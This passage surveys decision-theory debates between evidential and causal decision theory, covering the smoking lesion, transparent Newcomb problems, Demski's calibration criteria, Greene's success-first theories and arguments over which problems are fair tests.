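In this version, however, people control only what they decide. If a decision to smoke always succeeds, it is worth 10 − 20 = −10. A decision to abstain is worth 0.34 × 10 − 20 = −16.6, because 34% of people who decide to abstain smoke anyway. If EDT ranks decisions instead of acts, it also recommends deciding to smoke, because the lesion doesn't influence decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle of maximising utility applies only to options that the agent can adopt at will. Abstaining is not such an option for people who may smoke despite deciding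 not to.

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses a similar case devised by Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners each choose whether to inform on the other, but either may slip and do the opposite of what he chose. Their tendencies to slip are highly correlated, though neither influences the other. A prisoner's slips don't depend only on his beliefs, desires and deliberation, so knowing all about these would not screen off the correlation between the two men's acts.

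### Can deliberation remove the correlation?

Ellery Eells turned the tickle defence into a general argument in the early 1980s. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. Knowing these beliefs and desires then screens off the act from the common cause, as in Eells's graph of Newcomb's problem. Richard Jeffrey, who had developed the standard version of EDT, reached a similar conclusion in 1981 without assuming a common cause. He argued that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, and that by then the act provides no further evidence. If either argument works for Newcomb's problem, EDT favours taking both boxes.

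Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains a difficulty that Brian Skyrms found and tries to remove it. Let *x* be the agent's current probability that it will take both boxes. Let the "gap" be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box, minus the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. As before, EDT favours one box whenever the gap is more than 0.1 percentage points.

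Skyrms assumed that the agent keeps raising the probability of whichever act currently looks better, and that the gap closes as the agent becomes certain of its choice. Suppose the gap is 3.92*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the agent's probability of two-boxing. The gap is 98 percentage points when *x* is one half. An agent that starts there becomes steadily more confident of one-boxing until *x* is about 0.03% and the gap is 0.1 percentage points. The two acts are then equally good, so deliberation stops. The agent reaches two-boxing only if *x* starts above about 99.97%.

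Huttegger replies that a tie between two acts is no reason to stop thinking. As long as the gap is open, the agent may have more to learn about its own inclinations. In Huttegger's model, this learning keeps closing the gap even while the acts are tied. Two-boxing then starts to look better, and the agent ends up certain that it will take both boxes, though it may first move towards one-boxing for a while.

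This result assumes that the agent can learn enough about itself to close the gap, or nearly close it. Huttegger grants that it may fail if the predictor knows something about how the agent decides that the agent can't find out. Such an agent believes that its choice depends on something other than its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it accepts, so in Huttegger's terms it does not see itself as acting with "integrity". The model therefore shows that EDT can favour two-boxing for an agent that understands itself well, but we can't tell whether an agent understands itself that well from a story that specifies only the predictor's excellent record.

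### Lewis's partly rational agents

David Lewis accepted in 1981 that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also apply to agents who are only "partly rational", and that we can still ask which choice would be rational for them. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act.

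Paul Horwich adds that people may know that their choices come from their beliefs and desires but not know how. Someone who isn't sure that they maximise expected utility may still learn something from their own act. Jordan Howard Sobel objects that even where the tickle defence leads EDT to the right recommendation, it does so for the wrong reasons.

Huttegger replies to Lewis that every theory makes demands that real people may be unable to meet. CDT, for example, requires them to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. Huttegger concludes that we should compare the best versions of the theories and treat who can use them as a separate question. This is reasonable if we want to know what ideal agents would do. But Lewis was asking about agents who are not ideal, and CDT requires less self-knowledge of them in the smoking case. By CDT's calculation, smoking has 10 more utility than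 abstaining for anyone who enjoys it, whatever their chance of having the lesion. EDT recommends smoking only to people who can identify the craving or whatever else leads them to smoke.

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski tried to construct agents that lack self-knowledge. Half of a population of robots gain 10 from smoking, and the other half lose 1. Any robot that is destroyed loses 100. A hunter has a list of the serial numbers of the robots that like smoking, and destroys them whether or not they smoke. Each robot uses its preferences to calculate what to do, but the part of it that stores beliefs has no access to them, so the robot can find out what it likes only by seeing what it does.

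Suppose the robots follow EDT, except that each has a 1% chance of smoking at random. If the smoke-lovers smoked whenever they could, smoking would be a sign of almost certain destruction, so they would stop. But smoking would be no sign of destruction if they smoked only at random, so they would start again. A reader of the post calculated that the smoke-lovers settle at smoking about one and a half times as often as the other robots, which makes about 60% of the robots that smoke smoke-lovers. Under EDT, smoking is then worth 10 − 60 = −50 to a smoke-lover, the same as not smoking. Smoke-lovers that follow CDT always smoke, while those that follow EDT hardly ever do, although smoking would be 10 better for each of them and the hunter would come either way.

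These robots have accurate beliefs about how often robots like them smoke and die, unlike the EDT followers who trusted the original table. Demski admits that hiding a robot's preferences from it is "simply a bad agent design".

Another reader showed that the same design can mislead CDT. Suppose smoking makes a smoke-lover ill later, so that it gains 10 from smoking if the hunter destroys it and loses 90 if he doesn't. The other robots would lose 100 by smoking, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot. The hunter always destroys smoke-lovers, so a smoke-lover would always gain 10 by smoking. But a smoke-lover that follows CDT thinks it has only a 50% chance of being one, and so of being destroyed. It calculates the value of smoking as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it smokes and gains 10.

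A third reader defended CDT, arguing that a robot that can't look inside itself is right to be cautious. Whether or not this defense succeeds, the two cases make it hard to blame EDT alone for what happens when a robot can't detect its own preferences.

### Are smoking and abstaining real options?

Jeffrey, in *Decision*, takes a more radical view, although he had earlier accepted that Newcomb problems are decision problems and that two-boxing is the right answer. He argues that they are ill posed because they supply too many probabilities. In the table, 76% of the people with cancer smoke, 45% of smokers get cancer, and 7% of non-smokers do. These figures already determine the odds that someone smokes:

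(0.76 × 0.073) / (0.24 × 0.447) ≈ 0.52

These odds correspond to a probability of 34%. Anyone who applies all the table's figures to themselves must therefore be 34% confident that they will smoke, and can't become more confident by deciding to smoke. Similarly, an agent in Newcomb's problem must give itself a 50% chance of taking one box if 99% of one-boxers find the box full, 1% of two-boxers do, and 99% of full boxes belong to one-boxers.

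Jeffrey thinks that as an agent makes up its mind in an ordinary decision, the probabilities of its acts change but the probability of each outcome given each act does not. In Fisher's story about a gene for smoking and cancer, the probability of each act given the gene stays the same instead. Jeffrey supposes that people with the bad variant have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke, and people with the good variant a 50% chance. Even a smoker who knew their variant could then not be sure of quitting or of continuing. Jeffrey concludes that "quitting and continuing are not options", and that the smoker is trying to discover which of the two chances applies to them. He compares Newcomb problems to Escher's drawing of an endless staircase, in which every step looks fine but the whole is impossible.

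This is a convincing account of someone who sees their own choice as a draw from the population. But a person can accept that 90% of *other* people with the bad variant keep smoking without thinking they are 90% likely to do the same. They may deliberate differently from those people, or know something about themselves that the statistics leave out. Jeffrey's argument therefore shows that a problem's author can't give an agent all the population's figures as beliefs about itself and also leave it free to choose, but not that no one could face the smoking problem.

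### Problems as functions

Demski's essay *coherent care* (2026) offers a general way to check whether an agent could be in the situation a story describes. Demski calls an agent's beliefs, preferences and available acts, taken together, a "decision-point". A decision-point may be all we need if decision theory is a source of advice, but Demski thinks it is not enough for testing a decision procedure. A decision procedure is a function from decision-points to acts. A decision problem is a function from a decision procedure to a world, which includes what the agent did and how well things turned out. Either function may involve chance.

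We put a procedure into a problem by running the problem with that procedure and seeing which world results. The problem may run the procedure at several decision-points, but it can't inspect the procedure's code. A predictor in such a problem therefore has to base its prediction on what the procedure would do in some situation.

The smoking lesion problem then has three steps. First, the agent gets the lesion with a probability of 20%. Next, the procedure runs with the beliefs in the table, and the agent performs whatever act it selects. Finally, the agent gets cancer with a probability of 80% if it has the lesion and 5% if it doesn't. If we insert CDT's procedure, the agent always smokes, and if we insert EDT's, it always abstains. Its chance of cancer is 20% in both cases, although it believes the chance is 45% for smokers and 7% for non-smokers.

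Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs the problem gives the agent match what happens when the agent uses that procedure. The simple version of the smoking lesion is not calibrated for CDT or EDT. Demski thinks it is "deeply unfair" to misinform an agent about its problem and still expect it to choose correctly. Even someone who disagrees can distinguish an agent that was misinformed from one that chose badly on good information.

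The simple version isn't calibrated because the lesion can't affect what the agent does. The procedure receives the same beliefs and preferences with or without the lesion, and the agent carries out whatever the procedure selects. An author can change this by letting the lesion alter the preferences the procedure receives, as with the craving, or override the act it selects, as with the slips. But the lesion can't affect which procedure the agent uses, because we insert the procedure when we run the problem.

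Demski's definition therefore leaves out the causes of the procedure, just as an intervention on the agent's policy does. In Neal's town, where upbringing influences both how people choose and what the predictor expects, inserting a procedure from outside breaks the connection between the two. The definition is useful for finding out what would happen to a procedure that someone installed in an agent, but it can't by itself represent a correlation that comes from how people got their procedures.

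### A prediction that cannot come true

Some problems have a more basic defect than false beliefs. In one version of transparent Newcomb, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can falsify either prediction by taking both boxes when it sees the million and only the second box when it sees that box empty.

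The other policies don't make accurate prediction impossible, but one of them causes a different difficulty:

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Predictions that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | One box |
| Both | Both | Both |
| One box | Both | Either |
| Both | One box | Neither |

An agent that takes one box only if it sees the million will make either prediction come true. It gets $1,000,000 if the predictor expects it to take one box and $1,000 if the predictor expects it to take both, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine which prediction it will make. So this version of the problem is not yet a function from procedures to worlds, because it allows two worlds for this policy and none for another.

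The graph of this version contains a cycle. An arrow runs from prediction to choice, because the agent sees what the predictor did. Another runs from choice to prediction, because the prediction is supposed to match the choice:

prediction → choice → prediction

The usual rules for causal graphs forbid cycles, since each variable's probability is calculated from the variables that come before it. The problem remains without the causal interpretation. Suppose an author claims only that 99% of one-boxers find the second box full and 99% of two-boxers find it empty. An agent that does the opposite of what the predictor expects makes this claim false too, because it never takes one box when the second box contains the million.

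The philosopher Christopher Meacham's solution, as MacDermott and colleagues describe it, is to ban agents from following a policy of always doing the opposite of what was predicted. This keeps the predictor accurate, but the policy is easy to carry out, and the ban doesn't explain why an agent couldn't adopt it. The ban also doesn't address the policy of doing whatever was predicted, which makes either prediction come true.

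MacDermott and colleagues' own version, in which the predictor asks only what the agent would do on seeing the million, avoids the cycle because the prediction depends on the agent's policy instead of its act:

policy → prediction → choice

The agent that does the opposite is no longer a problem. The predictor correctly foresees that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent then takes one box and gets nothing. This doesn't falsify the prediction, because the predictor never forecast what the agent would do on seeing an empty box.

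The predictor could also ask about other situations. Demski mentions versions in which it considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, or in both cases, and says the differences don't matter much on most theories. They do matter to updateless theories. Suppose the predictor judges correctly 99% of the time whether the agent meets its condition for the million:

| Condition for the million | Best policy | Expected payoff |
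|---|---|---|
| The agent would take one box on seeing the million | One box on seeing the million, otherwise both | $990,010 |
| The agent would take one box on seeing an empty box | Both on seeing the million, otherwise one box | $990,990 |
| The agent would take one box in either case | Always one box | $990,000 |

The policy that made accurate prediction impossible in the cyclic version is the best one if the predictor predicts what the agent would do on finding the box empty. An agent that always takes both boxes can expect $11,000 under all three conditions. An author who repairs the problem must therefore also specify which part of the policy the predictor examines.

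### Two kinds of calibration

Suppose the predictor in a repaired version of transparent Newcomb is perfect and gives the million only to agents who would take one box on seeing it. To find out what an agent would do, it simulates the agent's procedure, giving it the belief that the million is there. If the procedure selects both boxes, the predictor leaves the second box empty, so the simulated situation never occurs. The procedure has then reasoned from a false belief, but only in the simulation. Whether this makes the problem unfair depends on whether we count the simulated run, and Demski describes two versions of calibration that give different answers.

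**Observation calibration** requires that if the agent believes on seeing *o* that something has a 30% chance, it is true in 30% of the worlds where the agent really sees *o*. The definition applies to problems in which the agent responds to one observation at a time and doesn't remember earlier ones. It sets no requirement for observations that never really occur. Transparent Newcomb meets this standard for any procedure, because the million is there whenever an agent really sees it.

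**Subjective-state calibration** counts every occasion on which the procedure runs with a given set of beliefs, including the imaginary ones. Whenever the predictor consults an agent that would take both boxes, the agent is certain that the million is there, and it is wrong. To make the problem calibrated, the predictor has to imagine an agent that sees what *appears* to be a million and knows that it might be imaginary.

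This change can make CDT favour taking one box, just as the chance of being a simulation did in the original problem. A procedure that takes one box runs once in the predictor's imagination and once in reality. If we count the two runs equally, an agent that sees the million should think it has a 50% chance of being imaginary. Suppose it cares only about the real agent's winnings, and the real agent would take one box if it saw the million and both if it saw an empty box. Taking one box then causes a gain of $999,000 if the agent is imaginary and a loss of $1,000 if it is real, so the expected gain is $499,000.

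A procedure that takes both boxes would run with these beliefs only in the predictor's imagination. An agent with calibrated beliefs would know this, and CDT would tell it to take one box. So CDT can't recommend two-boxing here to an agent with calibrated beliefs.

Observation calibration favours updateless theories because it lets the predictor imagine agents who can't tell that they are imaginary. Followers of CDT and EDT rely on what they seem to see, so they get $1,000 where updateless agents get $1,000,000. Updateless agents also do better on average in the earlier case of the coin toss and the $5. Subjective-state calibration rules out the misleading belief, so agents who take their observations into account have the information they need to choose well.

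Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems to allow more problems. Almost any problem that meets subjective-state calibration can be redescribed to meet observation calibration, but the reverse seems to require limits on what predictors can do. Demski also dislikes that subjective-state calibration requires a rule for counting the occasions on which an agent might find itself, and how to count them is disputed. But Demski acknowledges that the two standards may turn out to be equally general. If they are, generality is no reason to choose observation calibration, the standard that favours updateless theories.

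### What calibration costs

Calibration causes a technical problem for EDT. If a procedure never selects a certain act, calibrated beliefs give that act a probability of zero, and EDT can't calculate what would follow from it. Demski considers three responses:

- EDT could avoid acts with zero probability, but then a problem could force it to do anything by giving every other act a probability of zero.
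- Every agent could have a small chance of performing each act by accident, as Demski's robots did.
- The requirement could leave out the probabilities of acts and cover only what would happen given each act.

Demski thinks it is a good option to give each act a small chance of happening, because agents who learn from experience also have to try things out. However, these accidental acts must be independent of the lesion, because if people with the lesion have more of them, smoking becomes evidence of cancer again.

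Updateless theories have their own drawback, which Demski calls "a real cost." They need the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything, but a decision-point contains only the agent's current beliefs. Each observation-calibrated problem has an updateless procedure that does best in it, but no single procedure does best in all of them, because the right starting probabilities differ between problems. CDT and EDT can work from the agent's current beliefs, though CDT also needs causal information. The drawback is small for agents that already have suitable starting probabilities, but it is not obvious what those would be for a real agent, or which mathematical facts they should include.

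Demski also concedes that calibration is unrealistic. Agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, and Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that they will become calibrated. A better requirement would concern what an agent could learn by facing a problem repeatedly. Demski uses this to answer Lewis, arguing that agents who can't introspect should still learn from experience how they tend to behave, and that this may be enough for the tickle defence.

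This is plausible for someone who has often decided whether to smoke, but less so for someone who meets Newcomb's predictor once. Someone who chooses only once may never get the evidence that would correct their beliefs, and Lewis could still ask what it would be rational for them to do.

### When a procedure doesn't fit

Demski's rule is that a problem used to compare two procedures should be calibrated for both. The simple smoking lesion problem therefore can't show that CDT is better than EDT, since it gives followers of both false beliefs. The versions with slips and with robots are better tests if each procedure receives beliefs that are accurate when it runs. EDT does worse than CDT in both versions if it ranks acts, but it does just as well in the version with slips if it ranks decisions.

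Demski goes further and suggests that it is usually a good sign if a procedure doesn't fit a problem, because a designer needn't worry about mistakes that the procedure will never have the chance to make. The main inspiration was *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), in which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers questions about functional decision theory. Suppose a blackmailer can predict perfectly who would pay, and threatens only those people. An agent that always refuses to pay can't receive a threat. If we supposed that it had received one and criticised it for refusing, we would overlook that it never receives any because it would refuse.

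But it can also be a bad sign when a procedure can't be placed in a problem. If the predictor in transparent Newcomb is perfect and considers what the agent would do on seeing the million, an agent that would take both boxes can never see it. This agent has avoided a good outcome, and Demski notes that Soares's title refers only to bad ones. To tell the two cases apart, we have to run the procedure from before the blackmailer or the predictor acts and see what the agent gets instead.

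## What does it mean for one decision theory to do better than another?

One way to score a decision procedure is to run it starting before the predictor acts. Another is to find the people who already use it and count their money. The two methods can rank procedures in opposite orders.

Suppose half of 1,000 agents carry a gene that inclines its carriers to follow CDT. Of the 500 carriers, 450 follow CDT and take both boxes, and 50 follow EDT and take only the opaque box. Of the 500 non-carriers, 50 follow CDT and 450 follow EDT. The predictor tests for the gene and puts the million in the opaque box only for non-carriers. The agents know these figures, but until it acts, no agent can tell whether it carries the gene or which theory it follows.

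| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 50, with $0 each | 450, with $1,000,000 each | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 450, with $1,000 each | 50, with $1,001,000 each | $101,000 |

The one-boxers are $799,000 richer on average because 90% of them lack the gene, compared with 10% of the two-boxers. The two-boxers still have $1,000 more in each column.

Now suppose an experimenter assigns the procedures by tossing coins, without changing anyone's genes. Half of each group then lacks the gene, so the two-boxers lead by $1,000. Finally, suppose the predictor ignores the gene and instead scans each agent's procedure after the experimenter has assigned it. If it forecasts the choice with 99% accuracy, the one-boxers are far ahead again.

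| How agents get their procedures | What the predictor examines | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gene makes CDT more likely | Gene | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Coin toss | Gene | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Coin toss | Procedure | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The procedures make the same choices in every row, yet the ranking changes twice. The graphs show why. In the first row, the gene is a common cause of the procedure and the contents of the box. The coin toss removes the arrow from gene to procedure, and the scan adds an arrow from procedure to contents:

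- First row: procedure ← gene → contents
- Second row: gene → contents
- Third row: procedure → contents

The EDT followers in the second row take one box only because they still believe the first row's statistics, so the problem is not calibrated for them. If they heard about the coin toss, they would realise that their choice no longer indicated anything about their gene, and they would take both boxes too. One-boxing costs them $1,000, but EDT would not recommend it to someone with accurate beliefs.

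### Eight readings of "better"

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* names a winner for only the first two of its eight readings of "better". The results of the others depend on which demons the agents meet, since a demon might punish people for adopting a theory, or for having programmers who adopted it. If the only "demons" are the gene test and the scan, we can work out all eight:

| What differs between the cases | Gene test | Scan of the procedure |
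|---|---|---|
| 1. A miracle overrides the agent's makeup at the moment of choice | CDT | CDT |
| 2. Actual agents tend to make different choices | EDT | EDT |
| 3. Actual agents adopt or apply different theories | EDT | EDT |
| 4. A miracle at the agent's making changes how it will tend to choose | CDT, unless the miracle also changes the gene | EDT |
| 5. A miracle at the agent's making changes which theory it will apply | CDT, unless the miracle also changes the gene | EDT |
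| 6. The agents' makeup inclines them to adopt different theories | EDT | EDT |
| 7. Programmers code their agents to prefer different choices | CDT, unless the programmers also control what the predictor tests | EDT |
| 8. Programmers are themselves inclined towards different theories | CDT, unless such programmers also differ in what the predictor tests | EDT, if they build what they believe in |

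In the last two rows, the "gene" could be a hardware component that the predictor checks. One commenter on the essay found the first and fifth readings hard to tell apart. They differ in the second column, because a miracle at the agent's making comes before the scan and one at the moment of choice comes after it.

The sixth reading gives the widest gap under the gene test. Non-carriers, who are inclined towards EDT, average $1,000,100, and carriers average $900. But the richest individuals are the 50 non-carriers who follow CDT against their inclination.

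### Is there a fact of the matter?

The essay concludes that the question of which decision theory does better is probably too vague to have an answer until we choose a reading of it, and that the answer then follows from the definitions. It compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language rather than one about the structure of benzene. Someone choosing a rule to live by may need a different reading from someone programming an agent.

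The essay introduces "Floating Decision Theory" to show that intuitions about choice can mislead. The theory agrees with CDT except when a person has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor, where it recommends floating gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but that doesn't support the theory, because people can't float. The author thinks Newcomb's problem has a similar flaw, because whatever makes the agent predictable also makes it physically impossible for the agent to choose differently.

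A commenter replied that a decision theory only has to deal with the options people have. Someone who suddenly remembers they are wearing flying boots should float. The reply also suggests that the two cases differ, because a person without the boots will fall whatever they decide, whereas an agent in front of the boxes will take one if it decides to, even if earlier causes determined that decision. The essay grants that ordinary choices have such causes too.

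Another commenter, Jessica, compared decision theory to chemistry before anyone knew about elements and molecules. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists each had their own ways of thinking about materials, and it might have seemed that none was best. Modern chemistry then proved far more accurate and useful than all of them. Decision theory has already produced probability theory and Nash equilibrium, and Jessica expects more discoveries of this kind. A later commenter thought the comparison worked only if decision theory is a tool for building useful agents. People who argue that EDT gives them a reason to cooperate across a multiverse seem instead to have in mind a fact about rationality that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

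Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and rationality*, sees a tension in the online "rationalist" community, where many people deny that there are objective facts about what anyone should do but still debate which decision theory is right. An anti-realist can reply that they are debating which theory best serves some shared purpose. They would then need to specify that purpose, as the essay recommends.

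The purpose may not be money. One commenter described someone who buys a sedan for $10,000, trades it and $5 for a motorcycle, trades that and $5 for a sports car, and sells the sports car back for $9,995. This person has lost $15 but has enjoyed three vehicles. Agents can also care about how they make decisions, which a ranking by winnings leaves out.

The essay makes a good case that "better" is ambiguous, but it goes too far in claiming that nothing remains to debate once we agree on the meaning. If we choose the seventh reading and ask what programmers should build, the answer still depends on whether the predictor examines the code or something the programmers don't control, which no definition of "better" can settle.

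### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich. They argue that everyone can foresee that one-boxers will end up richer, so a theory that recommends two-boxing must be giving bad advice.

Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their boxes were already empty, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had similarly argued in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrational people will be rich.

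Lewis had hoped that both sides could accept this moral, whatever they took rationality to be. To test it, he imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people who will make the choice that *EDT* calls irrational. The agent knows the policy and trusts the predictor's accuracy. As before, the "gap" is how much more probable a full box is if the agent takes one box than if it takes both. There are three possibilities:

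- If the gap is below 0.1 percentage points, EDT calls one-boxing irrational. The predictor therefore rewards one-boxers, which makes the gap nearly 100 points.
- If the gap is above 0.1 points, EDT calls two-boxing irrational. The predictor therefore rewards two-boxers, which makes the gap nearly −100 points.
- If the gap is exactly 0.1 points, EDT calls neither choice irrational. The predictor never leaves the million, which makes the gap zero.

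Each possibility contradicts itself, so there is no such problem. EDT followers can lose out by surprise, but they can't know while choosing that a large enough reward almost certainly goes with the choice EDT forbids, because EDT would then recommend that choice. CDT followers can know this about the choice CDT forbids, and in Newcomb's problem they do. One-boxers can therefore consistently treat their riches as evidence of rationality, and two-boxers can consistently refuse to. Lewis called this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality*, a later paper on the argument, also concludes that the argument doesn't settle the dispute.

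*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) discusses a version of the two-boxer's reply from a 1999 book by James Joyce. Rachel takes the thousand, while Irene refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits she wishes she were the refusing type, but she is wishing for the options Irene had, and she still thinks anyone with those options should take the thousand. Yudkowsky answers that Rachel only needs to be someone who would refuse the money, for whatever reason, and doesn't need Irene's genes or way of thinking. That is true if the predictor responds to how people will choose. In the gene population, however, Rachel should wish for a different gene, and becoming a one-boxer would only cost her $1,000.

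Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* defends two-boxers with a case like the gene test. An observer fills the opaque box for people it judges to have blue eyes. Month after month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and green-eyed Green takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is richer because of better opportunities, and would be even richer if he took both boxes. EDT also recommends taking both boxes here, because people know their own eye colour. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a property, E, that one-boxers tend to have. On this account, one-boxers are rich because they have E, just as Blue is rich because of blue eyes.

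Whether the parallel holds depends on how E is related to the agent's procedure. If E only accompanies one-boxing, as blue eyes might, an agent that decided differently would have had the same opportunities. But if E is the procedure itself, as it appears on a scan, the agent has the opportunity to win the million *because* of how it decides. Wells can still say that the act of taking one box didn't create this opportunity. That defends the act of two-boxing, but following CDT may still have harmed the agent.

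### Testing theories like medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the dispute as a question about how to design an experiment. Researchers testing a medicine decide what to vary, hold other influences fixed and measure the effect on the disease. In Newcomb's problem there are three natural experiments:

- Vary the act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause. Two-boxing wins by $1,000.
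- Vary the act but let the prediction vary with it. One-boxing wins, though this measures a correlation and not an effect.
- Vary the decision theory and hold fixed everything the *theory* doesn't cause. Theories that recommend one-boxing win, because the predictor responds to the difference.

If both boxes are transparent, two-boxing does better in the first two experiments, but one-boxing still does better in the third. Greene thinks the third experiment best explains why some people would take one box whether or not both boxes are transparent. These people can care about causes as much as two-boxers do, but they consider the effects of something other than the act.

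Greene calls theories that do well in the third experiment "success-first". The case for them starts from the idea that weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all stop people from getting what they want. If we remove those differences, it would be odd for rationality to become another obstacle. Greene finds a precedent in the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and picking at random wins half the time. Most people say heads, so they win much more often than that. Schelling inferred that the rule that works best is rational, whatever its justification.

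Greene also rejects the idea that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards agents it expects to one-box, and testing for irrationality instead would make it a different decision problem. Two-boxers who think one-boxing is irrational should accept that rational agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

The third experiment differs from counting the money of a theory's actual followers. In 2010, Christopher Meacham suggested that we have some reason to favour one theory over another if we expect its users to be generally richer. Taken literally, his suggestion would make the first row of the gene example a reason to favour EDT. Greene's experiment would assign theories independently of the gene, as in the second row, so it would favour two-boxing. Greene also favours smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because a smoker's decision theory has no effect on whether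 she has the lesion.

An experiment needs facts about what happens, but decision problems often describe only what an agent believes. Nozick originally wrote that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and we can't calculate average winnings from someone's confidence. Greene therefore assumes that the real chances match the agent's beliefs. The experiment begins when the agent could first adopt a theory. If the prediction came before the agent was born, comparing richer and poorer agents would test whatever produced them, which Greene calls an "agent generator", rather than their rationality.

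A two-boxer can accept all three results and deny that the third is relevant to rational choice, because the agent in front of the boxes is choosing an act, and the first experiment measures what that act will achieve. Greene's main reply is that rationality shouldn't be a handicap, which two-boxers such as Lewis dispute. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

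### Which problems are fair?

Any theory can do badly if someone pays people not to follow it. Suppose a demon fills the opaque box for everyone who follows CDT and leaves it empty for everyone else, whatever they choose. If people know which theory they follow, EDT followers also take both boxes, since their choice is no longer evidence about the contents. CDT followers then get $1,001,000 and EDT followers get $1,000, though both make the same choice. A demon that filled the box for everyone except CDT followers would reverse the result.

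Greene excludes such cases because the reward depends on which theory the agent follows. A demon that kills everyone who follows CDT is no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning every patient who received a flu treatment would be no evidence that the treatment is ineffective. Newcomb's predictor is different because it would give the million to anyone it expected to take one box, including someone who had never heard of EDT.

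Yudkowsky offers a more exact test. A problem is "decision-determined" if the process that produces the outcome uses no fact about the agent except what sort of choice it makes in the decisions it faces. Newcomb's problem passes if the predictor treats all methods of choosing alike. Nozick's version fails because it penalises people who toss a coin. The gene test and the demon also fail.

Past results can't show that a problem passes. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month, so the outcome seems to depend only on the choice. But everyone who took B happened to have the same genotype, and B would have made people with the other genotype ill for only a day. Someone with that other genotype who knows all this would be foolish to choose A. Judging theories by average winnings in the gene population would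 be a similar mistake.

Yudkowsky also defines a narrower class of "action-determined" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent actually does. No agent can beat a well-informed CDT follower on these problems. In the wider, decision-determined class, no agent can beat "Gloria", an imaginary agent who works out which sort of decision leads to the best results and makes it. Both claims follow almost directly from the definitions. Whether CDT or Gloria does best therefore depends on which class we use for the comparison.

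A defender of CDT can argue for the narrower class by saying that we make decisions to bring about good results by acting, so rewarding people for predicted decisions is as arbitrary as rewarding them for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with Derek Parfit's case of a driver stranded in the desert. A selfish stranger would have to spend $20 on food and fuel to rescue the driver, and wants $100 in return. The stranger isn't trying to reward irrationality and only wants to know whether the driver will pay. People do judge each other's intentions from faces and voices, with some success. If such judgements affect the outcome even slightly, the problem falls outside the narrower class.

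This is a strong reply to the objection that such problems are artificial. Yudkowsky claims only that CDT followers who expect such problems, and care about nothing but results, would want to decide differently. He doesn't claim that this proves CDT irrational.

But the definition of "decision-determined" is flawed because it mentions only decisions that the agent definitely faces. If the stranger judges perfectly, a driver who wouldn't pay never gets home and so never faces the decision about paying. Read strictly, the definition therefore excludes the desert case, and it excludes transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor for the same reason.

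Allowing every hypothetical decision wouldn't fix this, because a demon could then give $1,000,000 to everyone who *would* take both boxes in a Newcomb problem that will never occur. This demon would reward a choice rather than a theory, but it would still favour CDT over EDT, as the first demon did. It might be better to allow a hypothetical decision only if the agent would face it under at least one available policy. The desert case would then count as fair, because the driver would face the decision about paying if they were willing to pay. The demon's case would count as unfair, because no policy would lead anyone to face its Newcomb problem.

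### Can EDT followers end up poorer?

Wells accepts that comparing winnings can be informative if everyone has the same opportunities, and claims to have found a case of this kind that EDT followers lose. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent has to take the box, and can either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying seems obviously foolish. But after the coin toss, a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecasts whether the agent will pay and sets a light:

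| | Forecast: the agent will take it for free | Forecast: the agent will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | On | On or off, by coin toss |
| Bill in the box | On or off, by coin toss | Off |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

An EDT follower who sees whether the light is on will pay for the box either way. If it is on, paying is evidence that the predictor forecast payment, in which case the box must contain the cheque. With the light on, paying has an expected value of about $2,900, compared with about $2,700 for taking the box for free. If the light is off, the values are about −$3,700 and −$3,900.

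Before looking, however, the EDT follower would rather not pay $3,000 for nothing, so it spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. It then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT follower looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Because a fair coin determined the contents, Wells concludes that the two had equal opportunities and that EDT is to blame for the difference.

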